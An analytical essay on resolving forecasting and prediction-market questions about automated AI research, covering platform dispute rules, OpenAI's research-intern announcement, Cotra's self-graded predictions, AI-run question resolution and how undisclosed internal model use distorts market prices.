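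The administrators can also clarify an open question. They are most willing to do so when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without substantially changing its meaning. Otherwise they often have to annul it, which forecasters can find hard to predict. Metaculus (2022) asked whether its own question about Russian troops in Kyiv would resolve as Ambiguous. The 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and the Kyiv question did resolve as Ambiguous.

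Creators have much more freedom on Manifold. Under the site's moderator guide, a creator's ruling stands if anyone could defend it, "even if poorly". Moderators may suggest a different outcome, but they can impose one only if everyone agrees that the ruling contradicts the criteria, or if the creator is cheating. A creator who profits from an ambiguous ruling usually gets a warning the first time. If a creator has disappeared and the criteria are hard to apply, three moderators must all agree on an outcome, or the market resolves N/A.

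Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome with a bond, typically $750, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting the same amount.
2. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that one too, it goes to a vote.
3. Traders submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote for about 48 hours.

According to Polymarket, a proposer who wins the vote on a dispute gets the bond back plus half of the challenger's. She stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so the risk is worthwhile only if she is more than two-thirds sure of winning. Someone with $10,000 of shares in the market has a much stronger reason to contest the outcome.

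Token holders formally have the final say, but they pay close attention to Polymarket's staff. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) cites an analysis that found their votes had never overturned a clarification by Polymarket. Token holders who vote with the minority can lose part of their stake, so each tries to guess how the others will vote, and a staff statement is an obvious thing to agree on. On Polymarket's American version, the staff decide outcomes directly.

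In March 2025, Polymarket's staff failed to sway the vote on how to resolve a market about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that a Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes of voting left, too late to change the result. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99% of the vote although there was no confirmed deal. Shepstone reports that one holder had controlled about a quarter of the votes.

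Kalshi handles the whole process in-house. Its markets team finalises results, and traders can submit a non-binding "Request to Settle". Kalshi's published contract terms allow it to start a formal review "at its sole discretion". The Outcome Review Committee, part of Kalshi's board, can then make a binding decision. Shepstone found no arbitration or independent appeal. In January 2026, Kalshi wrongly graded several markets on how many games American football teams would win, and at first gave the winners only their stakes back. It paid them in full after coverage of the mistake drew more than a million views.

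Kalshi and Polymarket can also settle the same event differently. In February 2026, both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform during the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared on stage, danced and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi's rules didn't count dancing in the background, and it was unclear whether she had sung, so the exchange settled at the last traded price of 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's rules relied partly on "a consensus of credible reporting", and most major outlets wrote that she had performed, so Yes shares paid $1 each. The two exchanges' markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI also use different sources, so an ambiguous remark by Sam Altman could lead them to settle differently.

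### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI that could do AI research at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The following spring, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the September goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

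On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research intern goal, according to its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says a research intern must be a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's March description could reasonably have expected a system that needed less help. But it would be unfair to say that OpenAI simply lowered its standard between March and September, since human interns also work under direction and Pachocki's October prediction, as reported, did not include the word "autonomous".

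Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. They were also asking each other for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

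The figure of 3.1 is less impressive than it sounds. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running for 24 hours counts as three workdays, however little it achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly says that the number shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI cautions that its available computing power had grown a lot, which would also lead to more experiments, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

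Data on whether agents complete their tasks is more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. OpenAI's definition also includes tasks of "a few days", which are longer still, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

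OpenAI doesn't state how often a system must complete a task that takes several days to qualify as an intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. That's true, but OpenAI also volunteered the intervention figure, which it could have left out if it were determined to exaggerate.

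### One announcement, five questions

Forecasters could have tried to ask about this milestone in any of the five ways below. They'd have got very different results:

| What the question requires | Resolution after the announcement | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces an automated research intern by 30 September 2026 | Yes | None |
| OpenAI reports a High level of AI self-improvement | Still open | OpenAI's verdict on that level |
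| A panel confirms that the system works autonomously | Probably No | Records of the work, and results on tasks lasting days |
| OpenAI's research staff shrinks by 10% within a year | Still open | Headcount at both dates |
| An AI passes a named research benchmark | The announcement doesn't affect it | A score from an eligible test run |

The announcement question is easy to resolve only because it gives an exact deadline. OpenAI's stated goal was to have an intern "by September". If the question had used that phrase, a strict reader could have argued that 6 September was too late.

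OpenAI's post mentions its Preparedness Framework in connection with hacking but doesn't report whether any model has reached High for self-improvement. The question is about what OpenAI reports, so it wouldn't matter if an adjudicator thought that an AI intern used daily by most researchers comes close to the "mid-career research engineer assistant" in the definition of High.

A panel would have the most difficulty because it would need to know what the interventions were. Approving a plan is very different from finding the agent's mistake and explaining how to fix it. "One or more" interventions could mean two or 40, so the published figure isn't enough to apply even the ten-instruction test in the Jaff bet. I expect a panel deciding on the published evidence would reject the claim of autonomy, but mainly because OpenAI hasn't provided proof.

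The staffing question could resolve No even if OpenAI is right about its intern, because a growing company can automate research and keep hiring. OpenAI's post gives no headcount, and it uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A question writer would have to use the same definition or find a different source.

OpenAI took the tasks it measured from its researchers' daily work and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Nobody outside the company can rerun the tasks, so OpenAI's success rates can't resolve a question about a public benchmark, even though they may be more informative about research.

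FutureSearch considered a related question whose criteria require a system to be "autonomous". Its AI forecaster slightly lowered its estimate because of that word, and gave 43% after OpenAI's announcement. The uncertainty was largely about whether the adjudicator would accept the announcement, so the 43% is a poor measure of how good OpenAI's system is.

The outcome of such a question could also depend on the platform. Suppose it asked only whether OpenAI would have an "autonomous research intern" by the end of September, and never defined "autonomous". Metaculus might annul it. A Manifold creator could resolve it either way, and moderators would not overturn a defensible ruling. The creator could also choose a value between No and Yes, which Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for events that partly happened. On Polymarket, somebody would probably propose Yes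 based on the headlines, and holders of No shares would have two hours to post a $750 bond to dispute it.

Kalshi could again settle at the last traded price. If that were 43 cents, a trader who had bought Yes at 30 cents would make 13 cents even though no one had decided whether the intern was autonomous. This is a reasonable compromise when a dispute surprises everyone. But traders who expect the dispute have less reason to think about AI and more reason to guess the last traded price.

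### Changing the rules after trading begins

Manifold's *will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?* (2025) tests a prediction from *AI 2027*. Under its original rules, the market would resolve Yes on 1 February 2027 unless someone could demonstrate an economically valuable coding task that a person could do and AI couldn't. The task could come from any legitimate benchmark that AI hadn't saturated, and the creator gave SWE-bench as an example. That might have made Yes almost impossible, because some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct solutions.

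A trader who had apparently just bought 40 mana of Yes shares commented that being superhuman at coding takes more than doing well on individual tasks, since a programmer also has to set priorities. The creator agreed and set a much broader standard, under which AI would have to be able to replace any human developer "100%" in all their technical work, including designing systems, monitoring them and fixing them in use. Only work specific to AI research was exempt, because *AI 2027* treats it separately. The trader thought this was the right decision, "but different from what your resolution criteria implied". An AI-written summary of the creator's comment, dated 12 April 2025, then became part of the rules.

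The broader standard helped people who already held No shares and hurt those who held Yes. If it lowered the price from 45% to 35%, someone with 100 Yes shares would lose 10 mana and someone with 100 No shares would gain 10, although neither had learned anything about AI. Later traders would be unaffected because the price they paid would reflect the new rules. The creator could also have profited by trading before posting the clarification, though there is no evidence that this happened.

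The exemption, by contrast, makes a Yes resolution easier. An AI that could do every developer's job except write the code for AI research would pass the new test but might have failed the original. This is the most important change for readers interested in automated research, because the market could now resolve Yes while people still did all the technical work of AI research.

Metaculus would probably have accepted the timing of the edit, since *AI 2027* came out on 3 April and the market was at most nine days old, but it might have objected to the change in meaning. Polymarket prohibits clarifications that alter a question's "fundamental intent", but the creator could argue that the intent was always to test what *AI 2027* predicted. Such a rule gives little protection when the title, the criteria and the original prediction all differ.

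It would have been cleaner to leave the first market alone and open a second one with the new rules. The change would then not have hurt anyone who had read the original criteria, and the difference between the two prices would have been informative. The stakes were small, though, with 38 traders and about 2,700 mana in trades. The market stood at 40%.

Real-money exchanges also rewrite their rules after a dispute. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi faced complaints in early 2026 when it settled a $21.7 million market at the last price before the person it concerned died. Kalshi said the market's own rules already allowed this. It then amended its exchange-wide rulebook to authorise such settlements explicitly and let the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if needed.

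### Cotra grades herself

Ajeya Cotra, who defined the "parity" milestone, writes her own predictions and grades them. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and five she put at about 20%. Some of the tasks would be expensive to test, so she planned to rely on "the best judgment of my friends who really understand current AI capabilities".

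She returned to all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with these verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Task given 80% | Verdict | Task given 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
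| Video | Make a somewhat coherent four-minute video | Not yet, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

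The prediction about a mathematics paper is the hardest to grade. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software had verified. Cotra wrote on X that her prediction had proved wrong, but several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She conceded that this made the item ambiguous, but it felt "beaten in spirit" to her because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it.

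Her choice noticeably changes her score. Suppose the year had ended on 13 August, with the visual novel counted as met and the party and the short video as unmet. Her average Brier score over the ten tasks would be 0.16 if the mathematics paper counted as unmet and 0.22 if it counted as met, because she had given it only a 20% chance. Annulling it would give 0.17.

By favouring the spirit of the prediction, Cotra therefore made her own forecast look worse. That makes her easier to trust than someone who always decided that the spirit of a prediction supported their forecast. She still isn't a neutral judge, because the more tasks AI has completed, the stronger her case that progress is fast and the world is unprepared. But she published her reasoning, so readers can apply the stricter standard themselves.

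Wording can also change when the same person writes and grades a prediction. In January, the *Slay the Spire 2* task was to match a top player who'd had some time to learn the game, but in the August post it was to match one with 50 hours of practice. The difference didn't affect the result because AI was well short of either standard.

The change in definition matters more for automated research. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all of its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. By August, she had switched to a milestone called parity, the point at which the company would be better off losing its technical staff than its AI agents. She disclosed the change and thought the two milestones would arrive at about the same time. They might not, because a company's technical staff could be less useful than its agents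 and still be needed for half of its progress.

A self-grader can also give reasons for a miss that an outside judge wouldn't know. For December 2025, Cotra had predicted about $17 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She had worked from the survey organisers' starting figure of $4.5 billion, but a friend's research suggested it should have been about $6.4 billion. The same growth factor applied to the higher figure would have given about $24 billion. If the friend is right, that is a fair defence of her judgment about growth, though it doesn't change the forecast she submitted.

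Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable rated it likely that AI had organised a birthday party without anybody documenting it. Sol rated it unlikely, and Cotra agreed with Sol. Fable also graded the standard for the four-minute video as met at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

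### Leaving the verdict to AI

Bosse and colleagues used an automated system to write and resolve 1,499 questions. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro investigated each outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The researchers estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly and that 3.9% of the questions it writes need to be annulled.

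Both figures come from the expert's check of 100 resolutions, which found four mistakes, counting missed annulments, and three questions that needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues began by assuming that every possible rate was equally likely, which leads to this estimate:

estimated rate = (cases found + 1) / (questions checked + 2)

The error rate is 5 / 102 = 4.9% and the annulment rate is 4 / 102 = 3.9%. With so few cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, and the true annulment rate anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%.

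The system is much better at choosing between Yes and No than at identifying bad questions. It annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, whereas an annulment rate of 3.9% would imply nearly 60. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro alone would have annulled none, because it tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

That weakness would be much more costly on questions about automated research. In the hand-checked sample, the system was wrong on 2 of 97 valid questions and missed 2 of the 3 that needed annulling. If a set of questions needed annulling at a rate A, and the system did equally well on each kind, its error rate would be:

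error rate = (1 − A) × 2/97 + A × 2/3

With A at 3%, this comes to 4%. With A at 30%, which seems possible for questions containing words like "autonomous", it comes to about 21%. The two-thirds figure is based on three cases, far too few to be reliable, but a higher A would almost certainly raise the error rate.

The system also never had to resolve most questions of this kind. It drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine, after removing duplicates and any that its agents weren't "very certainly" able to resolve. A question about whether an AI company has automated its research would have had little chance of being kept. None of the 12 topics in the final set was AI research.

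Bosse and colleagues found it especially hard to confirm that something had *not* happened when the news wouldn't have covered it. Their example is a question about whether the American government had added at least five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got this wrong because finding no search results didn't mean there were no new names. An agent asked whether a company had automated its research would have the same problem, and would have no public list to check.

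The low error rate might therefore carry over to questions about what OpenAI announces or what score a public benchmark shows, but probably not to questions about autonomy. Newer models are better at research than those in the study. That would help them detect that an article calls the intern "automated" while the criteria require "autonomous", but they still couldn't inspect OpenAI's records.

### The letter of the rules or their purpose

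Traders use the rude word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The market was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a figure soon after the ceremony, without labelling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the lower figure, so traders who had correctly predicted the final audience lost.

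Such losses also harm the public, because a forecast is useful to them only if they can learn something about the event from its price. When a market pays out on the wrong audience figure, they learn about a newspaper's publishing schedule instead. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes another Kalshi market, on debt, in which many traders lost money on a technicality, and concludes that the market "clearly failed at its job".

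Questions with literal rules can also be easy to manipulate. One Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market resolved Yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. A question can be manipulated without false information, too. When traders bet on which words Coinbase would use in an earnings call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out the words at the end. A joke announcement could similarly settle a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI.

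Defenders of strict reading reply, reasonably, that traders can study the rules beforehand but can't know how a judge will think. Metaculus stays close to the text partly because any other policy is unfair to people who studied the wording. If two forecasters reasonably understand a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Even when everyone finds a literal outcome silly, those who read the rules carefully knew what they were predicting. Strictness also makes it harder for a judge to favour friends, or for an exchange to favour large customers.

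The Oscars traders could have read the rule about the first published figure, and traders in Polymarket's market on an American invasion of Venezuela could have read its definition of an invasion. In January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, and many people called that an invasion. The market resolved No because its rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. Traders who had bought Yes because of the title were unhappy, but a Yes would have been unfair to those who had relied on the definition.

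Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* praises strict resolution for its consistency, but notes that some traders abuse it by "dispute hunting". They challenge an outcome that nobody really doubts because the named source hasn't been updated yet or doesn't use the exact format required. Their disputes, which involve $750 bonds and days of voting, can delay payment for everyone.

These disputes are rare compared with the number of markets. Astral Codex Ten puts Polymarket at about a thousand resolutions a month and Kalshi at nearly five thousand. Of the disputes it reviews, it considers only the one over the Ukrainian mineral deal a real breakdown, and the rest honest disagreements over ambiguous rules. The blog says no one can specify every state of the world in advance, though it expresses interest in a proposal to have AI write out pages of edge cases. But most markets are about things like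 sports results. Questions about automated research are more like the one about President Zelensky's suit, where people agreed on what he had worn but argued for months about whether it counted as a suit.

An adjudicator can read a question strictly only if its wording is precise. "OpenAI announces" is usually precise enough, but "autonomous" doesn't specify how many interventions a person may make or how important they can be. Even an adjudicator who wants to be literal has to choose a meaning, because a dictionary definition doesn't determine whether an agent that needed one correction in six hours was autonomous.

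The purpose of the question doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. If the writer wanted to track whether OpenAI met its own goal, the September announcement suggests Yes, but if the aim was to learn whether AI could do research without a person stepping in, OpenAI's own intervention figure points to No. A writer could avoid much of this dispute by ruling on a borderline case before forecasting begins. For example, the criteria could specify that an agent still counts as autonomous if it finishes a three-day task after a person has twice approved its plan, but not if the person has had to find and correct a mistake.

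## Internal use that outsiders cannot see

Agreeing on what "autonomous" means won't settle a question if adjudicators can't see the research. Staff at the leading AI companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If AI takes over the rest of the work, this will probably happen first through internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work. The company might not disclose this for months, or might keep it secret indefinitely. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how likely the facts are to become public, and how soon.

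### What a price means when the facts may stay hidden

The fair price of a Yes share in such a question depends on three probabilities. Let p be the chance that the milestone happens before the deadline, d the chance that the public can establish this in time if it does, and f the chance of a false Yes if it doesn't. Then:

fair price = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If p is 30%, d is 50% and f is 2%, the fair price is 0.15 + 0.014 = 16.4%, just over half the chance of the milestone.

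A reader who knew d and f could work backwards from the price:

p = (price − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.164 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) = 30%, as it should. The trouble is that nobody knows d, and the result depends heavily on it. These are the values of p that fit a price of 16.4% if f is 2%:

| Assumed d | Implied p |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 25% | 63% |

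Two traders could therefore agree that 16.4% is the right price even though one thinks the milestone is unlikely and the other thinks it will probably happen.

Past cases don't help much in estimating d, the probability that a milestone reached inside a company becomes public, because outsiders don't know about the milestones that stayed secret. If AI companies had reached ten milestones and revealed six, an outsider would find only those six and might conclude that companies always reveal their milestones. So d has to be a guess, based on what companies have reason to reveal and who else could reveal it.

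The false-Yes rate matters most for unlikely milestones. If p is only 2% and the other numbers stay the same, the fair price is 0.01 + 0.0196, or about 3%, and the second term, the risk of a false Yes, makes up two-thirds of it. A 3% price on "fully automated AI research by next summer" may therefore mainly reflect the chance that a lenient adjudicator accepts an exaggerated press release.

Requiring better evidence reduces f, the chance that a question resolves YES when the milestone has not been reached. It usually also reduces d, the chance that the question resolves YES when the milestone has been reached. Suppose a stricter rule cuts f from 2% to 0.5% and d from 50% to 35%. The fair price falls from 16.4% to about 10.9%, although the chance of the milestone is still 30%.

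### When the news comes late

Disclosure lag is the time between a milestone and the point at which the public can establish that it happened. It lowers d even if every secret eventually comes out. Suppose a milestone has a 24% chance of happening next year, spread evenly at 2% a month, and the news always takes four months to emerge. If the milestone happens after August, the public will learn of it only after the year-end deadline, so the chance that the public will know in time is 8 × 2% = 16%.

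In general, if the total chance P is spread evenly over a period T and the lag is L, the visible part is:

visible chance = P × (T − L) / T

If the same 24% were spread over three years, 24% × 32 / 36, or about 21%, would be visible at the deadline. A fixed lag therefore hides proportionally more in short questions than in long ones.

A four-month delay before outsiders learn of a milestone affects a question's resolution more if the milestone becomes likelier as the year goes on, which seems realistic for AI. If the chance is 1% in each of the first eight months and 4% in each of the last four, the total for the year is 24%, but the chance that outsiders know about it by the end of December is only 8%.

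The lag also means that, late in the year, traders are betting on whether the milestone has already happened, which some of the company's employees know. In the example with the even spread, if September begins without any news, the milestone can't have happened before May, since the public would have heard by then. If it happens in September or later, the news will come too late. The question can therefore resolve correctly as Yes only if the milestone happened between May and August, which has a chance of 0.08 / 0.92, or about 9%.

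### Accepting evidence after the deadline

A question writer can fix most of this by setting separate deadlines for the milestone and the evidence. The criteria might require the milestone to happen by 31 December 2027 but accept evidence published up to 31 December 2028. With a four-month lag, that recovers all of the 24%. The adjudicator could declare Yes as soon as good evidence appeared, but would have to wait until the end of 2028 to declare No.

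The main drawback of a longer window is that forecasters get their scores a year later and traders have money tied up for longer. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere, a share worth 24 cents at resolution is worth about 23 cents a year earlier, unless the exchange pays interest. A longer window also leaves more time for a mistaken report to cause a false Yes. These drawbacks seem small compared with missing a third of the cases.

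A platform could learn something about d by running both versions of the question. Suppose the version that closes at the deadline trades at 16% and the one that accepts later evidence trades at 24%. If we ignore false Yes resolutions, these prices imply that traders expect about a third of the eventual disclosures to come after the deadline. The comparison wouldn't help estimate how much stays secret permanently, because that would lower both prices.

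Evidence that appears after a question's deadline counts only if it shows that the AI could already do the work before the deadline. Traders argued about this in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market based on a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at an Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The market would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had done it.

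Yudkowsky had already noticed the problem with disclosure. A public challenge on the same subject required the AI's developer to open-source it before the first day of the competition. He called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a No even if the technical capability existed, and said he stood by his forecast for the capability itself.

In early 2025, one trader suggested testing OpenAI's new o3 models on the 2024 Olympiad problems and counting a gold-medal score if OpenAI could confirm that the models hadn't seen those problems in training. Another trader pointed out that the AI was supposed to exist before the competition, and bet 10,000 mana on No. Christiano then ruled that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad, because his criterion was an AI "built before the IMO".

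His ruling still allowed late evidence. The Olympiad took place in July and the market ran until the end of the year, so a company had about five months to reveal a system it had built beforehand. One commenter thought such a system should count if its training data contained nothing from the competition. The commenter also said that people who saw a gold-medal AI as a close precursor to powerful AI might expect its maker to keep it secret for longer.

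The same distinction would work for automated research. If an AI from 2029 can repeat a laboratory's 2027 projects, that is no evidence about AI in 2027, particularly if it has had access to the papers from those projects. Dated experiment logs from a 2027 system would be good evidence, even if the company released them in 2028. Question writers also need a rule for vague dates, in case a company reveals in mid-2028 that AI has been running its research "for some time".

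Zvi Mowshowitz's Manifold market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* goes further in counting hidden systems. A model from any company counts if it reaches a threshold in testing or even during training, "whether or not" the company releases it and regardless of safeguards added afterwards. The definitions are those OpenAI had published by 19 December 2023, without later revisions. In July 2025 the most likely answer, at 23%, was the threshold for new machine learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement.

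But Mowshowitz still has to learn of a success to count it. He will pick a winner once he is at least 90% confident, and if nobody knows of any success by the start of 2030, "None known" wins. That option stood at 15%, which includes the chance that a company will have crossed a threshold secretly. The fallback rule is unusually well worded, because a result of "None known" doesn't imply that nothing happened.

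Secrecy could also cause the question to resolve to the wrong threshold. Suppose one company's AI crosses the research threshold in March and the company tells no one, while another company announces in June that its AI has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz would presumably choose biological weapons. Companies may have more to gain by hiding research ability than by hiding a dangerous skill they want to warn people about, so 23% could be too low as the probability that AI reaches the research threshold first and still be a fair price given how the question is likely to resolve.

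### How long companies keep models to themselves

Little data exists on how long AI companies use models internally before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the record of a closed workshop with company staff and outside experts, reports that researchers often start using new models before the public can. It describes this gap as one of the easier indicators to collect, but companies would have to disclose it.

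OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In early 2026, a reader of AI Futures Project's blog, who admitted to speculating, thought consumers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after developers had them. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and the reader doubted that Anthropic already had the newer model when it released the older one.

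The gap seemed to widen later in 2026. Anthropic's August risk report covered a model that the company had no plan to release, and by October its staff were using an internal model that they rated well above Claude Mythos 5. If a company never releases a model, the model's capabilities will never count toward a question that requires public access.

The public can also learn of a milestone long after it happens. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public waited nearly four months for Anthropic's declaration of 10 November. That is close to the lag in the example above, though one uncertain case can't show what is typical.

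A question about the largest training run of 2025 could have been hard to resolve even after the year ended. When AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions, it guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier. But it had "extremely wide uncertainty", because companies reveal so little about the computing power they use.

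In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and 11 of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

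Those who expected secrecy mostly argued, in 12 interviews, that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, they cited the shortage of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own experiments at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do $1 million worth of a researcher's work, in which case a company would gain more by using it than by selling it to customers. Some also worried about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model to imitate a better one. A company could avoid that by keeping its best model for internal use and selling a weaker version.

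The strongest argument for expecting release was laboratories' need for money, which came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said people overrate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Others thought governments would intervene, or that staff moving between companies would spread the secrets anyway.

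The study is useful for its arguments but shouldn't be treated as a poll, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample wasn't random. The interviews also mostly concerned whether companies would release such models, not whether they would reveal what the models had done. A company can keep a model to itself and still give an adjudicator enough information to resolve a question. For example, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad with an experimental model that it didn't expect to release for months. Its research intern announcement likewise relied on internal measurements.

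### What could bring the facts out

A forecaster can estimate d by listing the ways the facts could emerge and guessing the chance of each. If there are three, each with an independent 20% chance of revealing them in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three depend on the same executive deciding to talk, the chance is only 20%.

Most of the possibilities either don't cover internal research use directly or don't lead to full publication:

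| Source | Does it cover internal research use? | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Sometimes, but they usually accompany a release | Yes |
| Company risk reports | Yes, and they can include unreleased models | In part |
| California's SB 53 | It covers catastrophic risks from internal use, not how much research AI does | Mostly no |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Mostly no |
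| EU code of practice | Only to a limited extent | Summaries at most |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the company gives them access | Conclusions, with some evidence removed |
| Leaks | They can cover anything | Often, but without confirmation |
| Staff surveys | Yes | If the company chooses |

Model cards are least useful when a company reaches a milestone with a model it never releases. Risk reports can cover such a model, but the public version may sound more certain than the confidential one, as Anthropic's did in August.

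SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to see those summaries, and a company could comply fully without revealing what share of its research is done by AI. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely, so it has the same weaknesses as a source for resolving questions.

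Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send reports on their models to the AI Office. Toner and colleagues conclude that neither the code nor SB 53 reveals much about how far companies have automated their research. They add that the AI Act may not apply to internal use outside the EU, where most of the leading companies do their research.

New laws could require companies to disclose more, and the workshop's participants generally favoured greater transparency. But some with experience in government said that companies already share information informally, and that a strict legal duty might lead them to have lawyers approve every disclosure. The report also suggests giving governments detailed information and the public a more general account. That could be sensible policy, but it would help a forecasting question only if the public account included the fact needed to resolve it.

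Embedded evaluators seem the most promising source for forecasters. METR's researchers could study work inside Anthropic that no model card describes. METR could publish its conclusion despite the redactions, and an adjudicator may need only that conclusion. A question writer could name the evaluators as the resolution source and ask them in advance to answer one precisely worded question. The company would have to agree not to block either answer, because if it could block only a Yes, silence would suggest that the answer was Yes.

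Leaks are harder to plan for. Most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and automating research isn't illegal. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it may not cover someone who only wants the public to know that AI now does the laboratory's research. A leak also counts only if the question's criteria allow it. Accepting credible press reports raises d, but it also raises f, because a reporter's anonymous source can be wrong.

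Staff surveys gather answers from the people who see the work, but companies decide which results to publish. Anthropic likewise decides which results from its R&D Automation Index to publish.

Toner and colleagues write that companies disclose so little about their research because the data cost money to collect and competitors could use them.

### Employees who already know

Some employees don't have to estimate p. In the first example, where a share costs 16.4 cents, an employee who knows that her company has reached the milestone still can't be sure the question will resolve Yes. With d at 50%, a share is worth 50 cents to her, so she gains 33.6 cents on average by buying at the market price. An employee who knows that the milestone won't happen in time would value the share at 2 cents, because there is a 2% chance of a false Yes.

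Informed trading would therefore move the price towards 50% or 2%, and close to 100% only if the insider expected the news to come out. An insider who had bought shares would also have a reason to leak the news.

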